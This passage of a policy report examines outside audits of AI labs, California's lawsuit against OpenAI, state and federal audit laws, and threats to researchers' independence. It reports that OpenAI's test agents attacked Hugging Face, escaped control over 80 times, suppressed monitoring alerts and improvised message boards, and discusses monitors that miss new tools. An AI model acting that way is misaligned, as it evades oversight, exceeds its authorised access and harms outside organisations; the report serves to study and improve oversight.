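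The assessments most clearly affected what labs wrote and what they fixed. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey and to revise its sabotage report to resemble a version that METR (2026) had received on 3 March. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI also promised tighter safeguards for its research models. OpenAI was running its own investigation at the same time, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this it would have done without METR and Redwood.

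These assessments were unlikely to delay a release, because Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 when METR reviewed the two reports about it, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. An assessment is more likely to delay a release if it happens beforehand, as when Anthropic gave outside assessors a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for some risks, such as those from models acting autonomously. But if assessors find nothing alarming and the lab goes ahead, nobody outside the lab can tell whether a bad result would have stopped the release. A lab could make this clearer by saying in advance which findings would delay it.

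Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic did ask its own model, Mythos 5, to review the report, and let it search internal Slack channels, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. OpenAI later denied this kind of access to all four of its outside assessors. Mythos 5 may notice inconsistencies that people miss, but it can't provide an independent opinion of Anthropic, which trained it.

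### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

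Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents he describes as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most about $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

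California's case against OpenAI appears to rest mostly on the company's own disclosures. The complaint states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its November research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

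Outside assessment seems to play a smaller part in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The complaint's figure of about 700 attacking agents matches METR and Redwood's count. But California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI chose to test its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). To prove that, the state will need evidence of what OpenAI knew and how well its safeguards worked, and METR's agreement excluded the safeguards.

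Press accounts of the suit do not mention a whistleblower as a source. Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026) claims the complaint accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from raising safety concerns. Pravda.ru is a weak source, and neither the Associated Press nor AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions this accusation. Even if the claim is accurate, it would not mean an employee supplied evidence.

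OpenAI has cited the outside investigation in its defence. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, listed publishing "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps the company had taken since the attack. Some outside evidence also supports his argument that every major lab faces this problem. METR notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too, and links to a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. The existence of the same problem at other labs does not show that OpenAI took reasonable care, and no court has yet ruled on whether it did.

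METR and Redwood, which could only ask for data, investigated one incident in depth. OpenAI told the state about more than 80 incidents after Bonta's office served it with an investigative subpoena in October. The suit could still make labs more cautious about what they disclose voluntarily, because the state would have had less to quote from a company that had published less about its agents.

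## Laws and pledges that call for audits

METR and Redwood could investigate OpenAI only because the company let them in. Of the main laws and pledges in place by December 2026, only an Illinois law obliges labs to hire an auditor, and that duty starts in 2028. California has passed rules for auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. The EU's code of practice calls for companies to have outsiders test their models, and New York's law calls for them to explain how they use outsiders. The White House Accord is a pledge with no legal force.

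The table compares their terms. The details come mainly from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the California texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and two guides, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

| | Who must comply | Rules for the outsider | What becomes public | Penalty |
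|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Proven competence, including experience of working with frontier safety experts; no financial interest on either side; pay that does not depend on the result | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
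| California SB 813 | Auditors who want the state's designation | Technical expertise; freedom from the lab's control; market-rate pay that does not depend on the result | The state's criteria for designation | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with state law | No relationship likely to impair independence; no auditing of one's own work | The auditor's registration details and procedures | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
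| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Technical expertise; strict security and confidentiality | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to reduce risk | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | None, because it requires no audit | A safety framework more detailed than California's | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
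| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | None that a court can enforce | Whatever the companies choose | None |

### Illinois: did the lab keep its word?

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026.

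The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on safety frameworks, public reports about new models and honest statements about risk. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the company has given real power to the senior staff responsible for them.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. However, the law does not require the auditor to assess whether those processes would keep anyone safe. A framework has to cover ten topics, such as how the lab protects its model weights, but the lab decides what to promise on each. The engineer's nine-day gap could count as a material deviation if the lab had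 promised to monitor every tool its models use, but the auditor might find that the lab had complied if it had promised only "appropriate" monitoring.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for her work, including unredacted versions of documents the lab has published. The lab may make her read them on its premises and forbid notes and copies. The law does not mention interviewing staff or running the model, so how deep these audits go may depend on what auditors come to regard as good practice. They could range from below AAL-1, if the auditor reads only policies, to nearly AAL-2, if she insists on interviews and samples of logs.

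The lab also chooses its auditor, so it can keep a lenient one indefinitely or replace a strict one after a year. Gujarat's old system at least required plants to change auditors every three years, but its auditors still falsified many readings.

Before publication, the lab redacts the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. State officials can ask for the report, but the law entitles them only to a redacted version. The law exempts full copies held by officials from public records requests, which suggests that they may sometimes have one, but it doesn't require the lab to provide it.

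The maximum penalty for a first violation is about equal to the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues expect for an AAL-2 audit. A lab that skipped its first audit would therefore risk little more money than it saved. It would probably worry more about the publicity and the lawsuit, which only the Attorney General can bring.

### California: rules for auditors whom nobody has to hire

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), auditors the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. An IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes in its funding. The law states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California.

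AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with California law must join it. A group that only measures what a model can do might not need to register, because it is not checking whether the company obeyed a law.

A registered auditor must tell the company about any material gaps in her access. Outsiders would find this useful too, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish her report. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while she is working on the audit, so she could apply the day after she finishes. An auditor who hopes to work for the company has a reason to avoid annoying it.

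Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step towards later audit requirements, and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". Deciding who is qualified to audit before requiring labs to hire auditors makes sense. But Illinois's audits begin a year before California's registry has to open, so auditors may form their habits during the first compulsory audits, before California's rules can influence them.

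### Europe and New York: testing and explaining

The EU's code of practice explains how a company can comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show its compliance another way. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026.

Signatories of the code agree to have independent outsiders test each new model for systemic risks. The testers should get enough computing power and information, which may include the model's written reasoning and a version of the model with few safeguards. The code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release. This is an evaluation rather than an audit, but it happens before release, while Illinois's yearly audit may come months later.

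According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code exempts a company from using outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one that has already proved safe, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption accounts for the shortage of people who can do this work. However, a lab might also qualify because it offers poor access or insists on controlling publication, and nobody suitable wants the job on those terms. The Commission could prevent this by counting an offer as a reasonable effort only if its terms would let an evaluator work independently.

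California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model's catastrophic risks. Kodama and Chen, who work at METR, describe New York's RAISE Act as similar, except that it requires a more detailed framework and gives labs 72 hours rather than 15 days to report serious incidents. A lab can meet a disclosure requirement like SB 53's by stating that no outsiders took part. Even that statement helps journalists and customers, who can ask why one lab used outside evaluators and another did not.

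### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and, according to the Associated Press, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

The accord has no legal force, so a company can call anyone an "independent external auditor" if the public accepts the label. No court can rule that the auditor is too close to the company, saw too little or examined the wrong thing. OpenAI linked its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to the accord. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI complied with its safety framework, so their work would not satisfy Illinois's law. Goodfire is also helping OpenAI improve the same training that Goodfire is studying, and AB 1405 would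 forbid registered auditors from auditing their own work in this way.

The promise may still have some indirect legal effect. California is suing OpenAI over allegedly misleading statements about safety, and a state could bring a similar case against a signatory that falsely told the public it had an independent auditor.

### Two federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a national system of IVOs and, unlike California, require some labs to use them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Federally licensed IVOs would continually assess "very large" developers. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the thresholds at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months.

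These assessors would apply a stricter test than Illinois's auditors. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because an IVO would judge whether a lab's framework, if properly followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. A lab could not pass just by following a weak framework. But without agreed criteria for adequacy, a lab could look for a lenient IVO.

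The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. An assessor's warning could therefore reach an official with the power to stop a release. Illinois's law does not provide for this.

Anthropic has written a rival bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and its models. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it to the department. An outline Anthropic published in June limited the rules to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

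The 72-hour duty would make an evaluator answerable to the government as well as to the lab. In Illinois, an auditor gives her report to the company, which then has 30 days to publish it, so a dangerous model could be in use before anyone outside learned of the danger. The duty would also protect the evaluator, because a lab could hardly accuse her of disloyalty for obeying the law. But a lab might show an evaluator less if she may have to report it, unless the law also guaranteed her access.

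The reporting duty would probably rarely apply. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control, and the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. If the reporting duty uses a similar threshold, an evaluator who found the engineer's monitoring gap would not have to report it, because the gap would make a disaster harder to notice without making one imminent.

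Neither proposal was close to becoming law in December 2026. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues reported that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The existing bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. In November, Baker Botts still described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft.

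### Would a federal law weaken the state ones?

Both proposals would replace some state rules with federal ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would override state duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but leave states in charge of areas such as consumer protection. Trahan's office told Saxena that this would affect the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Illinois's audit requirement could be overridden before the first audit took place. The effect on SB 813 and AB 1405 is less clear, because those laws mainly regulate auditors rather than developers. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

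Critics of preemption can point out that states have acted while Congress has not. When Newsom signed SB 813, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said California was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A federal law could also miss labs that state laws cover. A lab with steady revenue of $1 billion a year would need an annual audit under Illinois's law, but it would earn only $3 billion in 36 months, too little to count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. If Congress overrode the Illinois law, that lab would no longer have to be audited.

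Anthropic's draft partly addresses this criticism because it would create federal duties in the same three areas where it would remove state ones. Its revenue threshold is also close to Illinois's, so most of the same labs would still face outside review. National rules would spare scarce evaluators from repeating similar work for several states. But Congress would have to pass the duties and the preemption together. Legislators could weaken the evaluation rules during negotiations and keep the preemption, which would leave states with less power to strengthen the rules themselves.

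Illinois's law already avoids duplication without preemption. It lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent and also require independent audits. Trahan's rewrite takes a similar approach, since it would override only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one. Courts might then have to decide which law is stricter, because Illinois's audit covers more companies but the FRONTIER Act's assessment addresses a more demanding question.

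### A captive industry

Compulsory audits would guarantee auditors an income from the companies they judge. If five labs had to buy audits, an auditor who lost one client would lose a fifth of her possible customers, so she might become less willing to criticise any of them. The auditing industry might also lobby to keep requirements that bring in fees, even if the audits found little.

Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, praises the FRONTIER Act for building a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers. Competition could lower prices and improve methods. It could also make auditors more lenient, because labs are the customers, and a lab that is legally required to buy an audit may want a clean report at the lowest price. The Gujarat experiment showed how large this effect can be.

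Licensing is the usual way to keep auditors honest. California can remove an auditor from its registry and will let the public report misconduct, and the FRONTIER Act would require very large labs to use licensed assessors. These powers should deter fraud, but a regulator will rarely notice mild leniency unless someone repeats the auditor's checks. A state could go further by assigning auditors to labs at random from a registry like California's.

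The objection is therefore a good argument against letting labs choose their auditors, but not against requiring audits. A lab that buys audits voluntarily also chooses its auditor, and can stop buying them.

### Do audits entrench large firms?

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned California legislators in 2025 that AI auditing was still developing and audits were costly, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Costs that barely affect a large company can keep a small one out of the market. Large companies' support for a new rule is also a reason for suspicion. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both the large AI developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing.

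The fees themselves are unlikely to protect the large labs from competition. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois's law covers. Start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue do not have to buy one.

A shortage of auditors could do more harm. A company that has just crossed Illinois's threshold may have only 90 days before the audit requirement applies, and the established labs may already have hired the best auditors. The state could give new entrants more time, or let them use an auditor who already works for a competitor, with protections for each company's secrets.

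The rules may also favour large auditing firms. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards are exempt from the law's separate independence standards. Accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, but most would need outside help to judge whether a test of an AI model is meaningful. Illinois addresses this by requiring auditors to have experience of employing or contracting frontier safety experts.

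### An audit as a shield in court

An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. If someone sued over personal injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). To win, the plaintiff would have had to prove otherwise, and the company would have held most of the evidence. A lenient certifier could therefore have approved an unsafe model and also made it harder for victims to recover their losses.

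Supporters of such a presumption can argue that it rewards labs for accepting outside scrutiny that no law requires. That argument has some merit, because SB 813 now gives labs little reason to hire an IVO. But labs would have received the same reward whether the certifier was strict or lenient, so they would have looked for a lenient one.

The legislature removed the presumption. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm. Illinois's law likewise preserves people's existing rights and remedies. A lab can still show a jury a favourable report, and the jury may give it too much weight. An injured person can also use an unfavourable report as evidence, which gives the lab another reason to want mild wording.

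How much protection an audit gives a lab should depend on what the auditor examined. Suppose the engineer's lab released its model with the monitoring gap and a customer suffered a serious loss that the monitor should have prevented. A report that the lab had published its framework on time would not show whether the lab had been careful. It would be good evidence of care if the auditor had reported trying a harmless test action in every tool and the lab had fixed each failure before release.

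## When a researcher is independent of the decision

An auditor would think to try a test action in every new tool only if research had already shown that monitors tend to miss new tools. A lab whose own monitor has this weakness might prefer that nobody publish the finding, so whether it gets published depends partly on what the researcher stands to lose.

### Four ways to depend on a lab

A researcher's independence depends on what a lab could do to her after an unwelcome finding. It could reduce her pay, including the value of her shares, end her job, or hurt her chances of getting another. It could also take away the models, data or colleagues she needs for her work, or forbid her to publish. A researcher may be independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, a professor with a permanent post may still need a lab's grant to pay her students.

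Suppose six researchers suspect that a common kind of safety monitor misses harmful actions in newly added tools. The table roughly grades how much each would typically depend on a lab that uses such a monitor.

| Researcher | Pay | Future employment | Access | Permission to publish | What she can study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab safety researcher with unvested equity | High | High | High | High | The real monitor, its logs and the people who built it |
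| Contractor who tests models for the lab | High | High, since the lab can simply not renew her contract | High | High | Whatever her task requires |
| Academic with a lab grant | Some | Low if she has tenure, higher for her students | Some | Low, unless the grant's terms restrict her | Public models and anything extra the lab shares |
| Non-profit evaluator | Low if donors pay | Some, because people move between evaluators and labs | High | Some, because the lab can usually redact | Internal systems within an agreed scope |
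| Government scientist | Low | Low | Some, unless the law compels the lab to cooperate | Low, but her own government may object | Unreleased models that the lab shares |
| Outsider using only public models | None | Low | Some, because the lab can close her account | None | The public product, with its model and filters combined |

The researchers who depend least on the lab usually have the least access to the monitor. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a study of technology companies' influence on universities, write that critical work on these companies' systems is nearly impossible without access that only the companies can give. Academics who want to do such work therefore have to expose themselves to a conflict of interest.

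Even the outsider in the last row isn't fully independent unless she can download the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers liked testing Meta's Llama models because they could run them on their own computers without risking account suspension. But a result about Llama may not apply to a closed model with more users and different safeguards.

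Some invented figures show why it helps to have both insiders and outsiders. Suppose an insider has a 60% chance of discovering a particular flaw but only a 20% chance of being able to publish what she finds. An outsider has a 10% chance of discovering it and a 90% chance of being able to publish. The public then has a 12% chance of hearing about the flaw from the insider and a 9% chance of hearing about it from the outsider. If the two work separately, the chance of hearing from at least one of them is about 20% (1 − 0.88 × 0.91). Doubling the insider's chance of publishing would raise the 12% to 24%, and doubling the outsider's chance of discovery would raise the 9% to 18%. The figures don't count flaws that a lab quietly fixes after an insider reports them, and those fixes are a large part of an insider's value.

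A researcher can have both independence and access. METR has much of both at Anthropic, although Anthropic can still end the arrangement. A government with legal powers has more secure access, as California showed when it subpoenaed OpenAI.

### Does a sponsor's money change the findings?

The best evidence comes from medicine, where companies pay for many trials of their own products. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and four colleagues combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

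Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first ratio and low for the second.

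The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who relied only on these checks would have missed the difference. The sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies, which was one warning sign.

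Sponsors can get a favourable answer from a well-run trial by choosing the question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of company-funded trials, most of which compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Even if such a trial is honest, a doctor can't learn from it whether a competitor's drug is better. An AI lab could similarly show that its new monitor catches more than its old one, without testing either on new tools.

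The pattern is starker in food research. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Among the studies that tested a drink's effects directly, including human trials, none of the 16 funded solely by industry found an unfavourable effect, while seven of the other 19 did. If funding made no difference, there would be a less than 1% chance of all seven unfavourable results falling among those 19 studies.

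None of these comparisons can prove that the money caused the difference, because companies may pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success. Cochrane's figures are averages, so they can't show that any particular study is biased. The review found too few papers on harmful side effects to conclude much about them. The rate at which sponsored studies report favourable results on harms could be anywhere from about a third lower than in other studies to nearly three times as high.

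It is also unclear how large the effect would be in AI safety. Medical researchers usually have to follow a detailed plan and measure agreed outcomes, whereas an AI evaluator can choose among many tests, which leaves more room for bias. But an outsider can repeat a test of a public AI model in days, while a drug trial may take years.

### Technology money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for similar dependence among computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for awards, grants and jobs from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

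Abdalla and Abdalla found 49 professors who had published on the ethics or social effects of AI between 2015 and April 2020, and could trace the funding of 33. Nineteen of those 33 (58%) had received research money or awards directly from one of the companies. Including student funding and past employment raised the number to 32 (97%).

These figures show how common the ties are but not whether they changed anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, and with 32 of 33 having some tie, there was hardly anyone to compare them with. They also counted a small award from many years ago the same as a large current grant. In their data, 58% of all AI professors with traceable funding (48 of 83) had also received money directly, so the companies don't seem to have favoured people who wrote about ethics.

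Abdalla and Abdalla compare the technology companies to the tobacco industry, which funded a research council that had spent over $130 million by 1986. The council spent most of the money on work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and its lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. The public learned the purpose of the funding only when lawsuits forced the release of internal documents. No such documents exist for the technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that researchers adapt their questions to what funders like, even if nobody asks them to, and do not claim that the companies intend to distort research.

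They favour cutting most financial ties between companies and academics over merely disclosing them. In AI safety, this would restrict research, because an academic who gave up a lab's money and model access would have only public models and whatever computing power her university could afford. Public funding could replace the money, but the lab would still decide whether to grant access unless the law required it.

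### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

A lab has more direct control over its own researchers, because it can stop them from publishing. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper. In it, she and her co-authors warned that ever-larger language models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from their training data, and could mislead people with fluent text. Google had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees.

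Gebru said Google would not tell her who had objected or give her a proper chance to respond. She asked for that information and a better review process, and said she would otherwise agree on a date to leave. Google ended her employment immediately, and she said it had fired her.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, though Google required two weeks. He said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. By his account, Gebru had set conditions for staying that Google could not meet, and Google accepted her resignation.

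The two accounts agree that she set conditions and that Google rejected them. Whether she resigned matters less for research independence than why Google objected to the paper. Academic reviewers routinely make criticisms like Dean's, and authors usually answer them by revising. The paper passed peer review and appeared at a conference three months later. By Abdalla and Abdalla's count, Google had sponsored that conference in each of its first three years, so a conference will evidently sometimes publish a paper that a sponsor objected to.

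Leaked documents give some reason to think that Google's reviewers considered more than a paper's quality. Abdalla and Abdalla cite instructions telling Google's scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams on certain topics. The instructions make it harder for outsiders to trust a review that Google carried out in private, though they don't prove that anyone blocked Gebru's paper to protect Google's image.

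### OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarised reporting by Wired. At least one other team member had left in the preceding months. Anonymous sources said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses and preferred to publish good news, like a report that its products saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

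OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist in 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should still discuss hard subjects. But he argued that OpenAI, unlike a pure research institution, puts AI into the world and so has to "take agency for the outcomes".

Kwon's argument is a reasonable account of a company's duties, since a company that learns its product is putting people out of work should do more than write a paper about it. But it is also why readers can't treat the company's research as neutral. If a team completed ten sound studies, five with good news and five with bad, and published only the good news, readers would get the wrong overall picture even though every published study was accurate.

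The public evidence for the accusation is thin. It consists of a farewell message and anonymous sources, and eWeek mentions no particular study that OpenAI blocked. Miles Brundage's earlier departure makes the accusation somewhat more believable. When he left OpenAI in October 2024, Brundage, who later led the proposal for AI Assurance Levels, said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding the team he led.

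Bad news about AI can also serve a lab's interests. Anthropic's chief executive has often warned of large job losses, and David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that suited it. An economist at Anthropic who found that AI had destroyed few jobs might therefore also have a result that was inconvenient for the company.

Cunningham now works at METR, where he studies how to measure AI capabilities, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. At OpenAI, he co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT. He probably has more freedom to publish at METR, but he is unlikely to have the same access to data about ChatGPT's users.

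In June 2026, OpenAI started a programme to let outside economists use its tools and data. OpenAI (2026) promised "credible, independent evidence" and said it would judge proposals on criteria including their rigour and their fit with the programme's priorities. The projects would also go through "review processes". The economists get access that few outsiders have, but OpenAI has a say in which questions they study. The programme would be more convincing if OpenAI published the list of rejected proposals and promised not to block any paper except to protect users' privacy.

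In the most prominent dispute of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. They said the company had punished them for speaking out or working with outsiders, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### How a lab can cut off an outsider

To test whether a monitor misses new tools, an outside researcher might ask a public model to use a new tool for a harmless action that resembles an attack. She would look like an attacker to the lab. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of several leading companies prohibited many of the tests that reveal a model's flaws, such as attempts to get round its safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account for such a test, often without explanation or appeal.

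By 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who showed that its model reproduced copyrighted images. Researchers in this position could lose hundreds of dollars in fees.

Researchers also fear being sued. US law lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or get round technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how far these laws apply to someone who tricks a chatbot, and that uncertainty may deter a graduate student from trying. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing.

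Longpre et al. concluded from discussions with colleagues that these risks lead some researchers to study less risky topics or share their results only with friends. They acknowledge that the sample was skewed. It left out people whom the risks had deterred from doing safety research at all, so it may understate the problem.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows published rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. The company would not be the only judge of good faith, whereas Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, and would be responsible for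 any misuse by the people they approved.

In return, researchers would stay within the agreed systems, leave other people's data alone, and report flaws promptly. They would keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so that the company could fix the flaw first. This rule comes from software security, where a company can often fix a flaw with an update. It works less well for a flaw that comes from a model's training, because retraining may take longer than 90 days. The same attack may also work on competitors' models, so telling only one company could leave the others exposed.

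Companies can object that criminals will claim to be researchers. The legal promise largely avoids this problem, because it protects only people who followed the rules, and a court can examine what they did. The technical promise is riskier, since a criminal whose account stays open could do damage before anyone reviews the account. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, requiring approval before the tests begin makes sense.

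OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope remained ambiguous. Two and a half years later, the AI Evaluator Forum was still asking labs for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, even for evaluators the labs had invited in. It also asked for broader access for independent researchers not embedded in any lab.

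Experts seem to see outsiders' access as useful but not the first priority. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists to rate 27 measures, including access for approved researchers with legal and technical safe harbours. The eight measures they recommended as priorities included audits before release and whistleblower protection, but not researcher access. But safe harbours cost much less than audits, so a lab could reasonably adopt them first.

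### Making room for independence inside a lab

Labs could also make their own researchers less dependent on them. A contract could give a safety researcher the right to publish after a review period of, say, 30 days. During that time, the company could ask for redactions for listed reasons, such as security, and someone outside the product and publicity teams would settle any dispute. Both sides would have clear deadlines. In Gebru's case, such a contract could have required her to submit the paper earlier and Google to give her its reviewers' reasons.

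A right to publish doesn't help a researcher if managers never let her start the study. A lab could address this by reserving some of her time and computing power for questions she chooses. OpenAI already does something like this for a few economists who work there part-time while holding university posts. The company says they "lead their own work".

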